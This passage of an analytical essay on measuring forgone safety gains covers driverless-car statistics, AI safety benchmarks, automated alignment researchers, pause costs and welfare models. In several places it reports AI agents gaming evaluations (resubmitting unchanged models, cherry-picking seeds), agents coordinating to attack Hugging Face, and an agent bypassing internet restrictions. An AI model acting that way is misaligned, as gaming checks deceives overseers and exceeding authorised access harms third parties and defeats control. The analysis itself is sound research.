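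At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately, but its serious-injury category includes them, so at most three of its crashes were fatal. If none were, that would be strong evidence that Waymo prevents deaths, but a total of three could easily be luck. The estimate of six is also uncertain, because the human rate includes driving on many fast roads that Waymo's cars rarely use. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths.

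It would therefore be wrong to assume that driverless cars could have prevented 95% of American road deaths. Deaths and serious injuries have different causes, and many people die on freeways, on rural roads or in weather that Waymo's cars have not driven in.

Waymo's researchers also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the simulations included only crashes that people had, so they can't show new kinds of crash that the software would cause. Studies that run AI only on mammograms with missed cancers have the same weakness.

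### RAND's model of waiting for safer cars

The calculations so far take the driverless car as it is. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) how many people would die if regulators kept such cars off the market until they were much safer than human drivers. Their method is a scenario model, which computes outcomes under assumed futures. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, stress that it doesn't predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve. The user supplies those assumptions, and the model calculates deaths in each year with and without automated cars. In simplified form,

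$$\text{lives saved}=\sum_t\Big\{M_0h-M_1\big[(1-s)h+sa\big]\Big\}$$

M₀ is the total number of miles driven if there are no automated cars, and M₁ is the total if there are. Automated cars drive a share s of M₁. The death rates per mile are h for human drivers and a for automated cars. All of these can change from year to year.

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If automated cars had driven 10% of the miles and been 10% safer, they would have saved 1% of those lives, or about 370. If they had been 90% safer, they would have saved about 3,300. Releasing slightly safer cars early therefore saves few lives at first, and saves many only if it leads to faster improvement or wider use later.

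Kalra and Groves compared three policies, under which regulators allow the cars when they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They ran the model on 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars reach consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
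| 90% safer than human drivers | By 2035 | At about the time of release |
| Automated cars drive 80% of miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this example, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths, even though people adopt the safer cars faster. Early release saved at least as many lives as waiting in every scenario over the long term. It also did so in nearly every scenario over the short term, with differences in the hundreds of thousands, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

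The 500 scenarios all come from one model and can share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers found that waiting could match early release only if cars improved quickly without widespread use, which they considered implausible. Models of delaying advanced AI depend on similar assumptions about what happens during the delay.

### What has happened since 2017

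Several of the assumptions in the early-release scenario can now be compared with events:

| Assumption | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Consumers can buy the cars in 2020 | The systems widely on sale still need a driver's constant attention; Waymo runs its cars as taxis |
| Automated cars drive 80% of US miles by 2060 | Waymo drives under 0.01% of them |
| The cars are about 90% safer by 2035 | Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones, in limited conditions |
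| The cars need wide use to improve quickly | Waymo got these results with a fleet of about 4,000 |

Driverless cars are far less available and less widely used than the scenario assumes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that even cars that can drive themselves part of the time, with a human ready to take over, are very rare. In the model, the half a million people die because a regulator holds back a car that is ready for sale. If no company had such a car in 2020, cautious regulation did not cause the deaths since then.

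Safety has improved faster than the scenario assumed, at least for Waymo on city streets. Its cars had driven 271 million miles in total by June 2026, while Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. Fast improvement without widespread use, the condition under which waiting does little harm, therefore looks less implausible than it did in 2017. But Waymo's engineers learned from a small deployment on public roads as well as from simulation, and a rule banning all driverless cars until they were 90% safer would have prevented that deployment. The evidence supports releasing a small number of cars early more than it supports selling slightly safer ones to everybody.

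### Could early crashes set the technology back?

Adoption is an input to RAND's model, so a terrible crash in the early years does not make anyone in the model less willing to buy the cars. But Teoh and colleagues mention two real crashes that reduced public confidence and ended the companies' programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

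Kalra accepts the objection. She told RAND that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and might cause the greatest loss of life of all. She says the right threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, which is more cautious than the model's results alone would suggest. RAND also discloses that Kalra's husband had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company and earlier worked on the Google project that became Waymo, and says this did not influence the report.

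So far, backlash has stopped individual companies but not the industry. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars in late 2023, but Waymo's cars went from 9 million driverless miles that year to 40 million in 2024. Cruise is also an imperfect test of the policy Kalra and Groves studied, which was to deploy cars that crash 10% less than human drivers, because Cruise's cars appear to have crashed more often than human drivers. The public might have reacted differently to cars that were slightly safer than human drivers and far more numerous than Cruise's.

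Any threshold also requires a way to tell whether a car has met it, and a 10% improvement is very hard to detect. At Waymo's benchmark for serious injuries, a car that was 10% safer would need to drive about 1.6 billion miles for an even chance of a statistically significant result. That is six times as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. A car that was 90% safer would probably show a clear difference within 30 million miles. Regulators could detect a small improvement sooner by counting minor crashes, which are more common but a poorer guide to how many people the cars would kill.

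## Safety progress that was not made

Research that makes AI models safer has no common unit of progress. Analysts of driverless cars can divide recorded crashes by miles driven. In AI safety, one team might report that its model resists more jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and another might report a higher score for honesty, but there is no agreed way to convert one result into the other. Counting papers or researchers measures effort instead of safety.

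The harm is also hard to count. An employer can see how many tasks a programmer leaves undone without AI, but if a developer never finds a way to stop its model deceiving users, many of the deceptions go unnoticed. Deceptions that a fix prevents leave no record. As substitutes for that record, analysts have used the safety score that a model's general ability predicts, the score that better training could reach, research that somebody could have done, and promises or precautions that a developer didn't carry out.

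### The safety score that capability predicts

A new model may score higher than an old one on a safety benchmark only because it knows more and reasons better. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often safety benchmarks track general ability. The title refers to presenting a capability gain as a safety gain.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They rescaled each test so that its scores had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to choose the weights. This method finds the weighted total on which the models differ most:

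$$c_i=\sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

Here z is model i's rescaled score on test j and w is the weight of that test. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the models' scores. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
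|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that graders prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

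The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so the top three benchmarks track capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test does. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely track capability. They also found that a benchmark's subject is a poor guide to whether it does. Researchers describe both ANLI, a set of language puzzles written to fool models, and jailbreak tests as tests of robustness, but ANLI had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, while jailbreak tests had negative correlations.

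Even the scoring formula can make the difference. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of this, has two parts:

$$\text{Brier}=E\big[(p-q)^2\big]+E\big[p(1-p)\big]$$

where q is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right when it has that confidence. Suppose model A is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Model B is always 80% confident and right 90% of the time, which gives 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Lower is better, so B wins despite its worse calibration, because the second part rewards accuracy. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with accuracy of 0.96 for the Brier score and only 0.20 for a measure based on the first part alone.

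### What is left after subtracting capability

Ren and colleagues report correlations, and an estimate of separate safety progress takes one more step. An analyst can fit a line that predicts the safety score s from capability and keep the remainder:

$$r_i=s_i-(\alpha+\beta c_i)$$

Suppose the line 40 + 5c predicts a model's safety score from its capability, c. A developer's old model has a capability of 2 and a safety score of 50, and its new model has a capability of 6 and a safety score of 72. The increase in capability predicts 20 points of the 22-point rise in safety score, so the other 2 points are separate progress. If a competitor's model with the same capability as the new model scores 80, the forgone gain relative to that competitor is 8 points.

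When safety tends to worsen as capability rises, keeping it constant in a more capable model can be progress. In the 2024 data, more capable models were more sycophantic, so a developer whose next model was more capable but no more sycophantic had done better than the trend.

However, the line is a poor estimate of the scores that capability alone would produce. The 26 models had all been trained as chatbots, and their scores reflect whatever safety work their developers did. A model on the line has had a typical amount of safety work for its capability, which may be a lot. If every developer's safety work became equally more effective, the whole line would rise and the remainders would stay the same. Companies that can afford the largest models may also spend the most on safety, in which case some of the line's slope is due to that spending rather than to capability.

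A gain that comes with capability can still benefit users, who are better off with a more truthful model whatever the cause. But Ren and colleagues would rather researchers put their effort into problems that persist or get worse as models improve than into problems that shrink anyway. They also warn that better scores on many safety benchmarks don't mean lower overall risk, because the same models know more about weapons.

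Some of the classifications are uncertain because they are based on only 26 models. Ren and colleagues classify Discrim-Eval's correlation of 0.33 as low because it is below 0.40, but its 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.6 even if the models were an independent sample, and several belong to the same families. The models are also old, with Llama 3 70B among the most capable. New training methods can change how closely a safety score follows capability, so Ren and colleagues recommend checking the correlations regularly.

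Researchers can avoid most of these problems by comparing one model before and after applying a safety method, although this does not show how much improvement was possible.

### How much of the gap a method closes

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) introduced performance gap recovered (PGR), which is a method's improvement over a weak supervisor divided by the gap between that supervisor and a ceiling. If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. The remaining 15 points are the forgone gain.

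Burns and colleagues tested pairs of models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Training the strong model to favor its own confident answers raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest strong model. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size.

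The results were worst for predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, where the PGR was usually about 10%. This is the most worrying of the three, since developers use such predictions to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues also thought their set-up might be too easy in two ways. Their strong models had learned from text by humans who could already do the tasks, and future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than today's models imitate a small model's mistakes.

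The ceiling is only the result of one training method, and another method can beat it. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) gives accuracy and PGR for two model families on a set of school mathematics problems, before and after an improvement in training. Each pair of results is enough to work out the supervisor's score and the ceiling:

| | Llama 3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
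| Accuracy before and after | 75.2%, 81.5% | 62.4%, 72.9% |
| PGR before and after | 7%, 121% | 51%, 90% |
| Implied supervisor's score | 74.8% | 48.4% |
| Implied ceiling | 80.4% | 75.7% |

The improved Llama model exceeded its supposed ceiling by 1.1 points. DeepSeek's accuracy rose more than Llama's (10.6 points against 6.3), but its PGR rose by only 39 points, compared with 113 for Llama, because Llama's gap was less than 6 points.

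*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) points out that PGR is meaningless when the weak supervisor scores higher than the ceiling. In one of its tests, the weak supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling was 89.1%. A strong model that scored 88.4% would have a PGR of −1.0/−0.3, or 333%, despite scoring lower than both.

### Why 0.97 against 0.23 is an uneven comparison

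In Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, nine AI agents raised the PGR on chat data from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97. If the two figures came from comparable efforts, the humans would have missed 74% of the available gap. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gives details that make it hard to believe the efforts were comparable.

The two humans spent seven days, perhaps 110 hours of combined work, tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents had 800 hours and could invent methods. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to try many random seeds and keep the one that scored best. On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and stopped using the weak supervisor. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

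The agents' best method kept some of its advantage on other data. It reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human result for coding. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

The failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 is also less informative than it appears. Anthropic's summary describes the method it tried as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues give its PGR as 0.78. The method improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise, and they suspect the signal they got from the model was too weak. The method with a PGR of 0.97 might do better in production, or just as badly.

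### Research that somebody could have done

Chen and colleagues used automated researchers on problems closer to those of deployed models: ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and following instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to propose training methods and test them on a small open model. Each test used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use benchmark data, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability.

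Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The winning methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising a method. All had at least a year's experience and had written a paper on one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented them. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

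Chen and colleagues nevertheless do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. This was a severe handicap because the scoring combined several benchmarks by a geometric mean. An idea that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero, where an ordinary average would give 53%. An idea that reduced general ability too much also scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero. An agent that scored zero could find the fault and try again, and some of the humans could presumably have done the same.

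The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If every method really closed 50% of the gap and each measurement had a typical error of 5 points, the best of 150 results would average about 63%, and the best of six would average about 56%. The agents would appear 7 points ahead without having a better method.

Anthropic's results for deception show how much the choice of human baseline matters. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the average human idea closed 20%. But Anthropic says that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 60% to 70%. Most of the difference between 85% and 20% therefore comes from comparing the best of many attempts with an average.

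A human idea can also score lower because of how somebody else turns it into a program. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) describes an idea whose scores varied by a typical amount, with 12 programs scoring between 86.25% and 87.5% on 160 questions. This two-question difference is too small to explain the results for deception, but large enough to change the ranking of two ideas with similar scores.

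*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports another automated agent that reduced safety failures more than baselines that could not adapt. Such a result may reflect the value of feedback as much as the quality of the agent's ideas. Chen and colleagues separated these two factors a little by comparing 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference, but all of the agents had read the published literature, so the experiment doesn't show what they could do without human research.

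### Was the better research feasible?

Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents running for 48 hours cost $960. They paid human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours. The $960 excludes the chips used for training and the work of building the system and its benchmarks, but it suggests that a developer who now leaves these failures in a small model is forgoing an improvement it could afford. This does not apply to a developer in 2023, when Claude Opus 4.8 was not available.

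There is less evidence for larger models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the 65%. Anthropic's full training also has to deal with problems outside the ten. For these reasons, the small difference between the two results does not show that most of the full training was wasted.

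Benchmarks exist only for failures that somebody has already recognised. Chen and colleagues note that some failures are too new or too rare to have one, and that others may appear only in tasks lasting days, which makes each experiment slow. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a further risk, that research on tasks that are hard to check will look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A developer relying on that research would record a safety gain when the model was no safer or had become more dangerous.

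Some agents tried to cheat even when the benchmarks were clear. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of these involved resubmitting an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. One such attempt reached the top three for its failure, though none became a reported result. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they often described what they were doing. Anthropic warns that this kind of monitoring might not work with future models.

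### OpenAI's promise of computing power

An analyst can use a developer's own public promise as a baseline. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than humans, and committed "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It has since described the promise as a commitment to AI safety, and disputes that it promised the compute to this team.

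One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. Call the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 100 units. The possibilities that the source mentioned imply very different amounts for the ten months or so that the team existed:

| Reading of the promise | Units due in ten months |
|---|---|
| 20 units every year | about 17 |
| 5 units every year for four years | about 4 |
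| 1 or 2 units a year at first, most of it in the fourth year | about 1 or 2 |

Tech Brew cites a 2026 *New Yorker* report that the team got only around 1% to 2% of the compute, on the oldest hardware. If that means 1 or 2 units, the shortfall was at least 15 units on the first reading and roughly nothing on the third. If the percentages are of OpenAI's compute at a later date, when the company had more, the team received more than 1 or 2 units.

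Even an agreed figure for the shortfall would measure computing power, not lost safety progress. If the team's results were proportional to its compute, it would have lost 90% of them by getting 2 units instead of 20. If each doubling of compute added one more result, it would have lost three or four. If it had too few researchers to use the extra chips, it might have lost nothing. OpenAI's other safety teams could also have used some of the compute, and the chips that went to products produced benefits of their own.

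Some evidence suggests that the shortage mattered. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes struggled for compute and that its research had become harder. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team still published the study by Burns and colleagues in December 2023, and that line of work has continued cheaply elsewhere, as in Anthropic's experiment with nine agents, which cost about $18,000.

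The refused requests would be a better baseline than the 20% because an estimate based on them would concern research instead of chips. If each request named an experiment, an analyst could check whether anyone ran it later, what it cost and what the results were. The analyst would still be estimating the progress forgone.

### What incident reports can show

After an accident, investigators often name a precaution that would have prevented it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and announced new security protocols.

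The obvious missing safeguard is effective isolation between the agents. If they had been unable to communicate, they could not have coordinated as they did. An attack might still have happened, because some agents might have tried it alone or found another way to exchange messages. An incident report can establish that a safeguard would have blocked the route the agents took, but estimating the harm avoided also requires judging what they would have done next.

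Anthropic has examined cybersecurity incidents involving its own models. It says that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it has since added tests for the behaviour. In one test, the model gets a misconfigured hacking exercise that it can't solve within the permitted limits, which shows whether it will break them. Anthropic probably had the technical means to build this test earlier, but it would also have needed a reason to choose it.

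Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. Suppose a developer could run 50 plausible tests before a release, but each takes a week and there is time for only five. One of the 50 would reveal the fault that later causes an incident. Afterwards, it seems that one week's work could have prevented the harm. But before the release, a developer choosing five tests at random had a 10% chance of including the right one, and running all 50 would have taken almost a year. The fair baseline is the best choice given what the developer knew at the time, which might include earlier incidents, warnings from staff or results from other companies. If an employee had proposed the right test and a manager had refused it, the case for a forgone safety gain would be much stronger.

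Incident reports also leave out companies that skip a precaution and have no incident, and companies whose precaution works. An analyst who reads only the reports therefore can't tell how often a safeguard is needed, how often it fails, or how much legitimate work it interrupts. A developer could measure all three for isolation by running the same agents many times in a simulated network, with and without it.

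## What a delay or a pause costs

When a company holds back a model, the feasible alternative is an earlier release. Usually nobody outside the company receives the model on the original release date, so no group's results can serve as the baseline. Analysts instead extend a past trend, compare events with a forecast, or model a world without the delay.

### Extending a trend

An analyst fits a line to past progress, extends it beyond the start of the pause and subtracts what happened. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the growth of the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at about 15 points a year since April 2024. If a pause of d years simply moves a line of slope b to the right, the loss at every later date is

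$$F=b\,d$$

At 15 points a year, two weeks of progress is 15 × 14/365, or about 0.6 points. A full year would forgo 15 points if the trend held, slightly less than the 17-point gap between GPT-5 (150) and GPT-6 Astra (167).

A loss of 0.6 points is too small to detect. Epoch re-estimates old scores as it adds data, and between two editions of its tables the score of OpenAI's o1 moved from 142.3 to 142.7, a change two thirds as large as the supposed loss. The slope is uncertain too, since a later Epoch estimate was 14 points a year. Over the roughly 13 months between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the gains calculated from the two slopes differ by 1.1 points.

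The subtraction can even give the wrong sign. Extending the line from GPT-5 at 15 points a year gives a predicted best score of about 166 when Astra appeared. Astra scored 167, so the estimated forgone gain is about −1 point, although OpenAI had paused some of its training during that period. This isn't a good reason to conclude that the pause made the model better.

The formula also assumes that lost time is never made up. If engineers spend the pause preparing the next run and catch up within two months, users lose something only for those two months. The index tracks the best model from any company, so a pause at one company may not lower it.

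### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's two-week pause in August came after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models before deployment, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The estimate of 0.6 points assumes that this partial pause at one company delayed everything by two weeks. The true delay could be shorter if other work continued, or longer if a later project was waiting for the results.

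In September, an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions. OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, as well as evaluations and any use of the models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, so the length of the pause depends on what its engineers find. On the same trend, 1.25 points would be forgone for each month of the pause if nobody else advanced the frontier.

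OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Because this comparison system exists, OpenAI could measure how much better it is than GPT-6 Astra. But that difference would overstate the forgone gain if the model was unfit to release. A fairer comparison is with a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra, released on the earliest date OpenAI could have fixed it, though nobody knows that date yet.

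### When the forecast is wrong

A shortfall against any projected baseline has two parts. Write V̂ for the projected value:

$$\hat V-V(\text{actual})=\big[\hat V-V(\text{feasible alternative})\big]+F$$

The term in brackets is the error in the projection. An analyst who reports the whole left side as the forgone gain assumes this error is zero.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, shows how large the error can be. The group later estimated that actual progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, then revised the figure to nearer 75%. At 65%, a year of real time covers 7.8 months of the scenario, which leaves an apparent shortfall of 4.2 months. At 75%, the shortfall is 3 months. The revision therefore changed the apparent shortfall by about five weeks, more than twice the length of OpenAI's August pause.

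The scenario's pace may have been unachievable from the start, whatever anyone decided, so those months were not necessarily forgone. To count part of the shortfall as a forgone gain, an analyst would have to name a decision that slowed progress, such as a cancelled training run, and estimate its effect separately.

Analysts can use the same subtraction to estimate a realised gain. American productivity has reportedly grown faster than its pre-pandemic trend, but the difference doesn't isolate AI's effect. Suppose output per hour grew by 1.5% a year before the pandemic and 2.5% a year recently. The extra percentage point is the combined effect of everything that changed, including which firms survived, where people work and who has a job. It also depends on which earlier years the analyst uses for the trend. To estimate AI's effect, the analyst would need to compare otherwise similar firms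 or industries that adopted AI at different times.

### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

Trends and forecasts put a number on lost capability but leave out the reason for pausing. Welfare models put the benefits of AI and its dangers on one scale. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, offers the simplest of them. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g while people use it, but carries a risk δ of human extinction in each year of use. After T years, consumption per person is c₀e^{gT} and the probability that humanity has survived is e^{−δT}. A planner chooses T to maximise

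$$e^{-\delta T}\,u(c_0e^{gT})$$

where u is the utility of a person's consumption and death counts as zero. One more year of use adds growth worth g but risks everyone's life with probability δ. The planner should stop when the two balance:

$$v(c^*)=\frac{g}{\delta},\qquad v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000.

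Suppose growth is 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year, so g/δ is 10. The planner uses the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to people, which Jones describes with a parameter γ. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption is worth the same. Then v equals 6 plus the logarithm of consumption relative to today, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction during that time.

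With γ = 2, utility has an upper bound, and v becomes 7c − 1, where c is 1 today. It reaches 10, the value of g/δ, when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. The planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. Doubling the annual risk to 2% lowers g/δ to 5, which is below today's v of 6, so the planner never starts, whatever the value of γ.

These results also show how much a permanent ban would forgo. At a risk of 1% a year, using the AI for the best length of time raises expected welfare by about 12% with γ = 1 but by only 1.4% with γ = 2. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up". He uses them to show how the best length of time depends on the risk, and it falls from 40 years at 1% to zero at 2%.

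A second version of the model includes medicine. The extinction risk now comes once, when people adopt the AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
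| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little extinction risk, but longer lives justify a lot. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are measured in the same units, so the ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't limit the benefit of longer lives. Estimating the loss from a delay therefore mostly means estimating how much AI would improve medicine.

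### Adding a pause to Jones's model

In Jones's basic model, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, spread both over time and let the economy grow by 2% a year without AI. This change alone reduces the loss from restraint. With γ close to 1, 10% growth from AI and a 1% risk, the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15.

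Houlden then modeled a six-month pause before using an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% annual risk. The pause lowers the annual risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. Across the cases he considered, the effect ranged from a gain of 3.27% of all future welfare to a loss of about 0.4%. The pause raised welfare only when γ was low and either the planner cared a great deal about the future or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. In the other cases, postponing the growth reduced welfare by more than the added safety raised it.

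He also calculated the best length for a pause if the risk keeps falling during it. If the risk falls 10% a year, a 5-year pause lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. He originally found that a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low.

In August 2025 Houlden published a correction to these results. The original code had found local optima, pauses that were better than slightly longer or shorter ones but not the best overall. New code found non-zero optimal pauses that the first version had missed. He left the original table in place, so readers who skip the note at the top will think the case against pausing is stronger than it is.

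A search for the best pause length can fail this way under Jones's rule. An AI with 10% growth and a 2% risk is not worth using today. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the AI becomes worth using after 1.8 years, when the risk falls below 10/6, or 1.67%. A program that starts from no pause and tries adding a month finds no improvement, so it stops at zero and never tries a pause long enough to make the AI worth using.

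### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about the dangers of such AI, compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day. If a successful launch would prevent most of those deaths, more people would die the longer it was delayed.

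He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average and that superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years, by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as

$$(1-x)\cdot 1400>40$$

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below 97%.

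People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let m₀ = 1/40 be the annual death rate before the launch and m₁ = 1/1400 the rate after it. The risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. Expected years of life with a launch at time t are then

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\big(1-p_0e^{-rt}\big)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

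$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and p*, the risk at which people should launch, is about 19%. They should then wait eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If safety work halves the risk each year, they should wait until it falls to about 3%. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, they should launch at 69%, because waiting gains them so little. Waits are short when progress is very slow or very fast, and longest when it is somewhere in between.

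However, the formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual rate is about 0.8% of the world's population (170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year), because most people are young enough to have low death rates for decades. Using 0.8% instead lowers p* from 19% to about 6% and lengthens the wait from a risk of 20% from eight months to about 11 years. The correct wait is somewhat shorter than 11 years, since people now alive will die at higher rates as they age. But for a delay of a few years, the actual death rate is a much better guide than the average lifespan.

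### Assumptions that reverse the answer

Bostrom added further considerations to the model one at a time. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong gives the best waits for each combination. These are the results for an initial risk of 50%, with each row keeping the assumptions of the rows above it:

| Assumption added | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
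|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of distance | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years are worth less the longer the life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

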